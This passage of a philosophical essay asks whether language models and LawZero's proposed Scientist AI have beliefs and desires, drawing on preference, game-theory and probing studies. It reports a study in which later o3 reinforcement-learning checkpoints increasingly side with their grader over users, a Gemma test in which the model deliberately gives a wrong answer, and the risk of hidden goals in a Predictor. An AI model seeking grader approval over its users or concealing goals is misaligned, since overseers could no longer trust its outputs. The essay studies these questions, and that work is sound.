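Several groups have tried to discover what models want by giving them choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave many models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then looked for values that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

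Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1/2, a model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time when the average values differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 2.

No set of values can explain preferences that are mostly circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three outcomes, there are eight possible patterns of preference between pairs, and two of them are circular, so a model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of cases. For the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1%. When those models answered open-ended questions, they also chose the outcome with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. Both results are evidence that the models' answers were not purely random.

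Preference rankings don't show how many final desires a model has. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of 500 outcomes would take about 3,770 yes-or-no answers, so the models' preferences look complex. But a few general values, such as a concern for human welfare, might generate most of the ranking when combined with beliefs about what each outcome would lead to. Most of the preferences would then be derived, and their variety would partly reflect the range of the model's beliefs.

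Some of the rankings may also depend on how the researchers asked. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about values varied a great deal with the format of the question. In a case study, they gave GPT-4o the option of answering that it valued the lives equally, and its preferences between nationalities mostly disappeared. When an agent has to choose between two outcomes it is indifferent to, a slight verbal habit can decide its answer and be mistaken for a value.

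How much this counts against real preferences depends on why the answers vary. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the general strategy of denying that a model has an ability because its performance isn't robust. It gives the analogy of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers or cheated. But failures don't always show that an ability is missing. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. People also make systematic mistakes. They typically weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, so how an option is described can change what they choose, but we don't conclude that they have no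 desires.

This defence works better for some preferences than for others. If a model wanted to be helpful, and a confusing question led it to do something unhelpful, the failure would be like miscounting the letters. But GPT-4o's preference between nationalities mostly disappeared when the question became less restrictive, so the question probably produced it. Anyone using the 500 outcomes to measure how complex a model's desires are would need to remove such effects first, and the remaining desires might be much simpler.

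Games provide a different kind of test because a player's choices have consequences within the game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had chatbots play both roles. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder, while the GPT-4 version made the same offers either way. But the GPT-4 version tended to ask for less as a responder if it had already been the proposer.

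Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can reason strategically about other agents. The result doesn't settle whether playing another role changed what a chatbot believed or what it wanted. Suppose a chatbot is splitting $100 and wants only to keep as much as it can. If it thinks an offer of $30 has an 80% chance of being accepted, it can expect to keep 0.8 × $70, or $56, on average. An offer of $50 with a 95% chance would leave it with only $47.50 on average. If playing the responder then convinces it that the $30 offer has just a 60% chance, the average for that offer falls to $42, and it should offer $50. A chatbot might also switch to $50 because it had come to care about fairness.

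A game in which the other player can't refuse would help to distinguish these explanations, because a selfish player would then have no reason to give anything away. Mei and colleagues used a range of games and estimated that the chatbots acted as if they wanted to maximise the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. This desire is very simple, but a player who has it may still need detailed beliefs about how the partner will respond.

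In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) gave models known beliefs to discover a desire. This reversed the earlier method, in which an observer inferred the gardener's credences from a known desire. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader.

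This is better evidence of a desire than a stated preference is, because the researchers separated two aims that would usually lead to the same behaviour. If the teaching worked equally well on every version, the difference between earlier and later versions must come from something other than the beliefs taught, and a stronger desire to please the grader is a natural explanation. The experiment tested which aim a model served, so it doesn't show how many aims a model has. A model that cared only about its grader's approval would still have a use for beliefs about anything a grader might test.

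Models may also have preferences that have little to do with helping anyone. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* cites a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which models chose images of high-frequency static over other images, and music over other sounds. If these preferences are stable, a model has at least a few desires beyond those its developers intended. They would still be few compared with the subjects the model can answer questions about.

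### The model or the conversation

An assistant's desires are hard to count until we decide what has them. The same model may be talking to millions of people at once, trying to win at chess in one conversation and helping someone write a eulogy in another.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend an interpretationist view of chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. They treat each conversation as roughly one agent with its own beliefs and desires. On their view, these states are real if the best theory of the chatbot's behaviour includes them, a standard Goldstein explains by comparison with geology. They reject the idea that a chatbot merely behaves as if it had beliefs and desires. Goldstein suspects that much talk of role play comes from mistakenly looking for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

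In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly favors the view that users are talking to what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the conversation so far. He considers the model itself an unlikely candidate because its weights are only numbers until a computer runs them. He also rejects a particular piece of hardware, since one machine serves many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. He compares threads to the television series *Severance*, in which one human body has two sets of memories, one for work and one for home.

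In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) doubts that threads are so well defined. Some versions of GPT-5 send different messages in a conversation to different models. Two companies' models could even take turns producing each word, and Congdon expects the result would still be coherent. A user can also tell an assistant to behave like a villain, or to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. Its apparent beliefs and desires then change at once, although the conversation continues. Congdon concludes that many of these states are better described as predictions that depend heavily on context, though a few preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, seem to persist.

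The villain example is less persuasive than it seems, because an actor who sounds angry in a role does intend to sound that way, even though the character isn't really angry. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin argues that treating models as mere role players raises the same problem, because role play normally requires someone to play the role. He grants that older models and base models may be more like exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, so nobody is the author of the whole. But the comparison fits assistants less well, because they keep a fairly consistent character, take in new information and work with other agents.

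The choice between these candidates affects whether the proportionality condition is met:

| Who has the desires | What it might want | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| The model, across all conversations | To be helpful, and a few lasting preferences | Everything in its weights |
| The agent in one conversation | To win this game of chess | The same weights, and the conversation so far |
| A character it plays, such as a pirate | Gold, revenge and a faster ship | Whatever a pirate would know |

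The pirate meets the condition most easily, because people who write about pirates give them human beliefs and desires in roughly the usual proportion. But he is also the candidate most people would regard as fictional. Meeting the condition is therefore little evidence that something has beliefs, as the thermostat and lectern examples showed.

The agent in the chess conversation is the hardest case for the condition. It may want only to win, but it runs on the same weights as the agents that write eulogies. If the user pauses the game to ask for the capital of Peru, it will answer "Lima". Supporters of the condition could say that the question gave it a new desire and that it acquired the belief at the same moment. This is no more plausible than it was for the lighthouse keeper, since the agent didn't have to learn anything to answer.

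Grace Helton's account of belief provides a different argument for treating the conversation as the believer. She holds that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Conversations don't change a model's weights after training, so nothing stored there would count as a belief. But an assistant can take account of what a user tells it during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, if Helton is right, models may still have beliefs in the form of temporary patterns of activity. This would reduce the number of beliefs to ascribe to a model, for reasons that don't depend on what the model wants.

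### Whether a shortage of desire would matter

If assistants turned out to want very little, perhaps only to help, Chalmers would not have to ascribe fewer beliefs, or near-beliefs, to them. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P, and he defines *quasi-desire* the same way. An assistant working on a puzzle, for example, has a quasi-desire to help solve it and a quasi-belief that a certain answer is correct. Interpretationists would call these a belief and a desire. Chalmers leaves open whether they are, because most philosophers don't think being interpretable this way is enough.

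Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have quasi-beliefs. It quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout and quasi-desires to cover the floor. If its map divided the flat into 5,000 squares and recorded whether each was blocked, an observer could predict its route by ascribing 5,000 quasi-beliefs and one quasi-desire. Inconsistent behaviour would reduce the number of quasi-beliefs more than a lack of desires would. Chalmers accepts that language models lack quasi-beliefs in domains where their behaviour is too inconsistent, but he thinks current models are consistent enough elsewhere to have a great many.

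DeVita objects that explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs are hollow because they use psychological vocabulary without describing the states inside the system. They might also miss states that are rich but unlike human ones. DeVita would replace them with diagrams of how information moves through a system. In the diagram for a belief-like state, a store of information receives a query and produces an answer with a degree of certainty from 0 to 1. The diagram for a desire-like state adds an ordering of the possible answers by how well they serve a goal. Since only the second diagram includes an ordering, a system could have any number of belief-like states without any desire-like ones. The proposal therefore doesn't even support the dependence claim. However, an ordinary search engine might also satisfy the first diagram.

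Desire matters more on Shevlin's view that belief comes in degrees, since one of his scales might be how much feeling a state carries. People may feel anguish at giving up a cherished conviction, whereas an assistant that wanted nothing would presumably not mind giving up any of its beliefs. Its states would then score lower for feeling, and they might also score lower for guiding action, if that were another scale. A complete lack of desire would therefore make all its beliefs less like typical human ones, without reducing their number or affecting beliefs about Peru more than beliefs about chess.

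Some desire may still be necessary on this view. Shevlin imagines aliens with an advanced industrial civilisation but without hunger, pain or any recognisably human emotion. He thinks people could hardly make sense of the aliens' behaviour, or even recognise them as intelligent agents, without ascribing to them at least coarse-grained beliefs, desires and intentions. This supports something like the dependence claim for agents that an observer has to interpret from their behaviour. But "coarse-grained" suggests that fairly simple desires could be enough, even for beings with sophisticated science.

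Grzankowski and colleagues likewise think that a system can meet the minimum requirements for a mental state while lacking much of what accompanies that state in people. They argue, for example, that a model that met Fodor's conditions for belief would have a lean but genuine kind of belief, even if human belief involves more. A model with no desires might fail to meet the requirements for belief, because part of a belief's usual role is to combine with desires to produce behaviour. Once a model has some desires for its beliefs to combine with, the account does not require it to gain more desires as it gains more beliefs.

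In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from ordinary descriptions of what language models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. They argue that these descriptions are literally true, then rely on plausible connections to infer mental states. Someone who answers a question typically knows the answer, and someone who knows something believes it. They similarly infer intentions and desires from actions such as making a suggestion.

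On this approach, the evidence for each belief is an answer, so an assistant that can correctly answer a million questions has very many beliefs, even if it wants very little. A critic might reply that answering a question, in the full sense, means trying to tell somebody something, which a talking clock doesn't do when it announces the time. If the critic is right, an assistant's answers can count as evidence of belief only if it wants to inform people, but that one desire would be enough for all million answers.

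Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that language models can't have desires because they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. They generally respond to such objections by arguing that models either have the supposedly missing feature or don't need it. Anthropic has found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what its models write, and calls the resulting patterns of behaviour "functional emotions". DeVita replies that nobody can say whether a model has functional emotions without knowing which theory of emotion is correct. Even if the objection succeeded, it would count against only part of Cappelen and Dever's argument. Their inference that models know and believe things because they answer questions doesn't directly appeal to pleasure. It would fail only if answering required a desire to inform and that desire required a capacity for pleasure.

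## Predictors built to have no goals

An assistant that wants only to help still has a desire, so base models, which get no later training in what people like to hear, are a better test of whether a system can have rich beliefs without any desires. The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would be an even purer case, because it would estimate probabilities and have no preference about what happens.

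Under the proposal, an agent is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. A program that classifies pictures as cats or dogs doesn't meet it if training rewards only accurate probabilities, but would if its programmers weighted cats twice as heavily as dogs. A base model isn't goal-directed by this definition either.

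A base model may still have to represent goals. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer what the likely author of a text believes and wants. For example, representing a landlord's desire for the rent helps the model continue the landlord's letter about a late payment. The model needn't want the money to do this. But a programmer can build an agent from the model by writing a goal into its input and carrying out whatever it predicts a person with that goal would do.

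### How Scientist AI would work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the system, was still developing it in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

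People's writing reflects their aims, so a system that learns to imitate writing may learn to imitate the aims too. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would record most text only as something that somebody said. If an author writes that AI will never surpass humans, the training data will record that the author wrote this, and the Predictor will separately assign a probability to the claim being true. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and mathematical proofs enter the data as plain facts.

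The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in it may depend on what happens after people receive the Predictor's answers. The data are fixed in advance, and developers may not even choose between two versions of the Predictor by checking which one's forecasts did better after release.

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides which answers to release. In LawZero's hypothetical example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that answer would lead to harm. The Scaffold compares the 30% risk with the risk of releasing nothing, and withholds the answer. The complete system therefore favours some outcomes over others, but through written rules that people can inspect.

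### Whether "predict accurately" is a desire

LawZero calls the Predictor disinterested, yet gives it "a single overarching aim", which is to model the world accurately. Its designers have this aim for it, but it doesn't follow that the Predictor wants to be accurate.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a similar point about language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The obvious candidate for a model's drive is to reduce its training loss, the score that penalises bad predictions during training. They compare ascribing this drive to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured animals that left descendants, but animals seek food, safety and mates. A neutered cat still wants food, although eating can no longer help it reproduce. Similarly, training may favour networks that predict well even if none of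 them wants to predict well.

The comparison shows only that a system need not want what its training selected for. Some people do want descendants, and a predictor might likewise want to be accurate. On Stalnaker's definition, such a predictor would be disposed to act in ways that would make its predictions accurate if its beliefs were true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

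A system that only publishes forecasts could do something similar. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a forecast of 99% would start a panic and raise the chance to 99%. Either forecast would be correct once published. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty would be 0.09 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second. A system that chose its forecast to minimize this penalty would publish the second, which would almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

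Bengio and colleagues would ask the Predictor what would happen if each forecast were published. It would give 10% in one case and 99% in the other, and the Scaffold would choose between them by rules written in advance. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the problem of having several self-consistent forecasts then arises for the Scaffold, not the Predictor. If the Predictor is not disposed to favour the forecast that is easier to get right, it lacks the footballer's kind of desire for accuracy.

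The Predictor could still be said to want to give the number that best fits its data, but it can do only one thing, whereas Bennett's squirrel does whatever it thinks will make it safe. By LawZero's own definition, a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in any way. This is so undemanding that a thermostat cares about the room's temperature, because the heat it turns on later causes it to turn the heating off. If the design works, the Predictor won't care about anything even in this sense.

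Base models don't seem to want accurate predictions either. When a base model generates text, there is no existing next word for it to get right. A surrounding program picks a word at random, using the model's probabilities, and adds it to the text. A model that wanted only accurate predictions could make its text predictable by repeating the same word forever. Base models do sometimes get stuck in loops, mostly when the user's settings cause the most likely word to be picked nearly every time, but otherwise they produce fairly varied text. Their training on existing documents never rewarded them for making the rest of a document easier to predict.

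Training might still produce a Predictor with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be dangerous, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share, before training starts, of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They give reasons to expect *C* to be small but don't prove that it is. The result also covers only dangerous Predictors, so it doesn't rule out a Predictor with a harmless desire.

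### Why goals are hard to attribute to language models

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which an observer who knows any two can often predict the third. Observers of animals usually start with some knowledge of the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what animals do. Observers of language models know only the actions and are unsure about both the desires and the beliefs.

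The behaviour is often ambiguous. In one test, a user tells Google's Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help to make a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma gives a wrong letter, as if to deceive the user, but often goes on to explain that it is deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma "wanted" both to refuse and to follow the instruction about format, and compromised. They add that it might also have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to leave out its usual disclaimer.

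It is hard to hold a model's beliefs fixed while testing for desires. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise, and they think the instruction may really have changed its belief. When they gave it an elaborate fictional role and then told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. An observer who assumed it held the same belief in both cases could easily misjudge what it was trying to do.

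They suggest that agents may be easier to study because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. A predictor only gives probabilities, so it has no other behavior to check them against.

### One aim and many beliefs

Suppose, though, that we grant a predictor a desire for the lowest possible penalty. Its beliefs then become unusually easy to discover. If its credence in rain is *p* and it answers *r*, its expected penalty under the squared score is

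*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

The expected penalty is lowest when *r* equals *p*. With a credence of 0.3, for example, it is 0.21 for answering 0.3, 0.25 for answering 0.5 and 0.3 for answering 0. An observer who knew about this desire could read the credence from the answer, provided the answer couldn't affect the weather. This is simpler than Savage's method, which required the gardener to compare many bets.

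Like the chess program, such a predictor fails the proportionality condition if only final desires count. If derived desires count, it meets the condition trivially, since it wants to answer 0.3 to one question and 0.05 to another only because those are its credences. It also meets the condition on the middle reading as long as its users ask about many subjects, because it then normally has something at stake in a rich range of situations.

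*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) contrasts a model that is good at questions about 1970s baseball, but poor at explaining how to whisk an egg, with one that is good at baking. Both produce text by predicting the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain why their abilities differ. If we described both as wanting to predict the next word, they would have the same desire, and we would have to explain the difference by their beliefs, which would depend on what each had learned.

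A predictor may represent more than its aim requires. Goldstein and Levinstein report work by Shai and colleagues on networks trained to predict sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks came to represent the probability of each hidden state and information about possible futures beyond the next symbol. For example, two hidden states might make "red" equally likely to come next but differ in what usually follows it. That difference would be as irrelevant to a system that wanted only to predict the next symbol as the capital of Peru is to the lighthouse keeper. It would be relevant if the system wanted to predict the whole sequence, and the system's training doesn't determine which of these desires it has.

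### Verdicts on a predictor without desires

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, so they can't ascribe beliefs to the Predictor if it wants nothing. But they may find it hard to be sure that it wants nothing. Nobody can follow all of the Predictor's calculations, so a user might predict its answers by supposing that it wants to be accurate and asking what the evidence supports. An interpretationist who thought this was the best theory would ascribe both a desire and a great many beliefs to the Predictor. But the user could predict the same answers by supposing only that the Predictor gives the probability its data support. This second description seems better, because the desire adds nothing to the prediction.

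Functionalists could reasonably disagree about whether the Predictor has beliefs. Evidence shapes its probabilities, and it can reason in steps. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor assesses them before giving a final answer. But its probabilities never combine with a desire to produce an action. It also keeps no memory between questions, so new evidence affects an answer only if the user includes it in the question or the developers include it in later training. Functionalists who think that taking part in reasoning is enough for belief might accept that the Predictor has beliefs, while those who require beliefs to guide action would not.

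Representationalists would look inside the network, where they might find a very large number of beliefs that need not match its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain representations that never show up in its answers or in the Explainer's statements. A representationalist might therefore conclude that the Predictor believes a bank is about to fail even though it gives this a probability of only 10%. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such hidden information "eliciting latent knowledge".

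### Information without belief

A middle position is that a predictor carries information about the world, as a tree's rings do, or has credences in a purely technical sense, without believing anything. Bengio and colleagues come close to this when they define honesty without mentioning belief. They call the Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and non-strategic, so that they depend on its data and starting assumptions and not on the effects they might have.

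Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers say a language model is 95% confident of something, they usually mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state like a person's degree of belief. They think models plausibly have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A probe that can identify true statements from a model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model believes them. The activity might instead reflect desires, if the model happened to have stronger desires about true statements than about false ones.

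The technical sense is also hard to apply to a base model. The probability that a model gives to "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is" is the probability that "Lima" is the next word, and a sentence with the same meaning could continue with "called" or "the" instead. This probability also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words. If the odds of "true" over "false" are three to one at the temperature used in training, the probability of "true" is 75%. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the probability to 90%, while doubling the temperature lowers it to about 63%. Keeling and Street suggest that the training temperature may be the least arbitrary choice, but think it is unclear how to convert probabilities of words into credences in propositions. The Predictor would avoid much of this difficulty because it gives probabilities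 that statements are true.

### What a user would lose

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use a probability of rain without settling whether its source believes anything. The probabilities only need to be accurate and informative. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling rainy days from dry ones.

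A user who denied that the Predictor has beliefs would give up the assurance that its answers are sincere. Keeling and Street note that many researchers want models to be honest about their internal states as well as accurate, and that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. A doctor who says that a treatment will probably work tells her patient about the treatment and also about what she thinks. If the Predictor has no beliefs, its answer can be neither sincere nor a lie, since a liar says what she believes to be false.

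The user could still ask whether the Predictor contains information that its answers leave out. Suppose it answers that a drug has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while a probe of its internal activity supports an estimate of 40%. Whether or not we call the answer dishonest, the user has good reason not to take the drug before finding out why the figures differ.

Ascribing a belief to someone also lets us expect them to rely on it in different situations. If a friend believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, we expect her to use this when planning a trip, addressing a letter or looking for an embassy. A user who ascribes no beliefs to a predictor can't assume this consistency and would need to test it by asking related questions, which would be sensible anyway with such an unfamiliar system.
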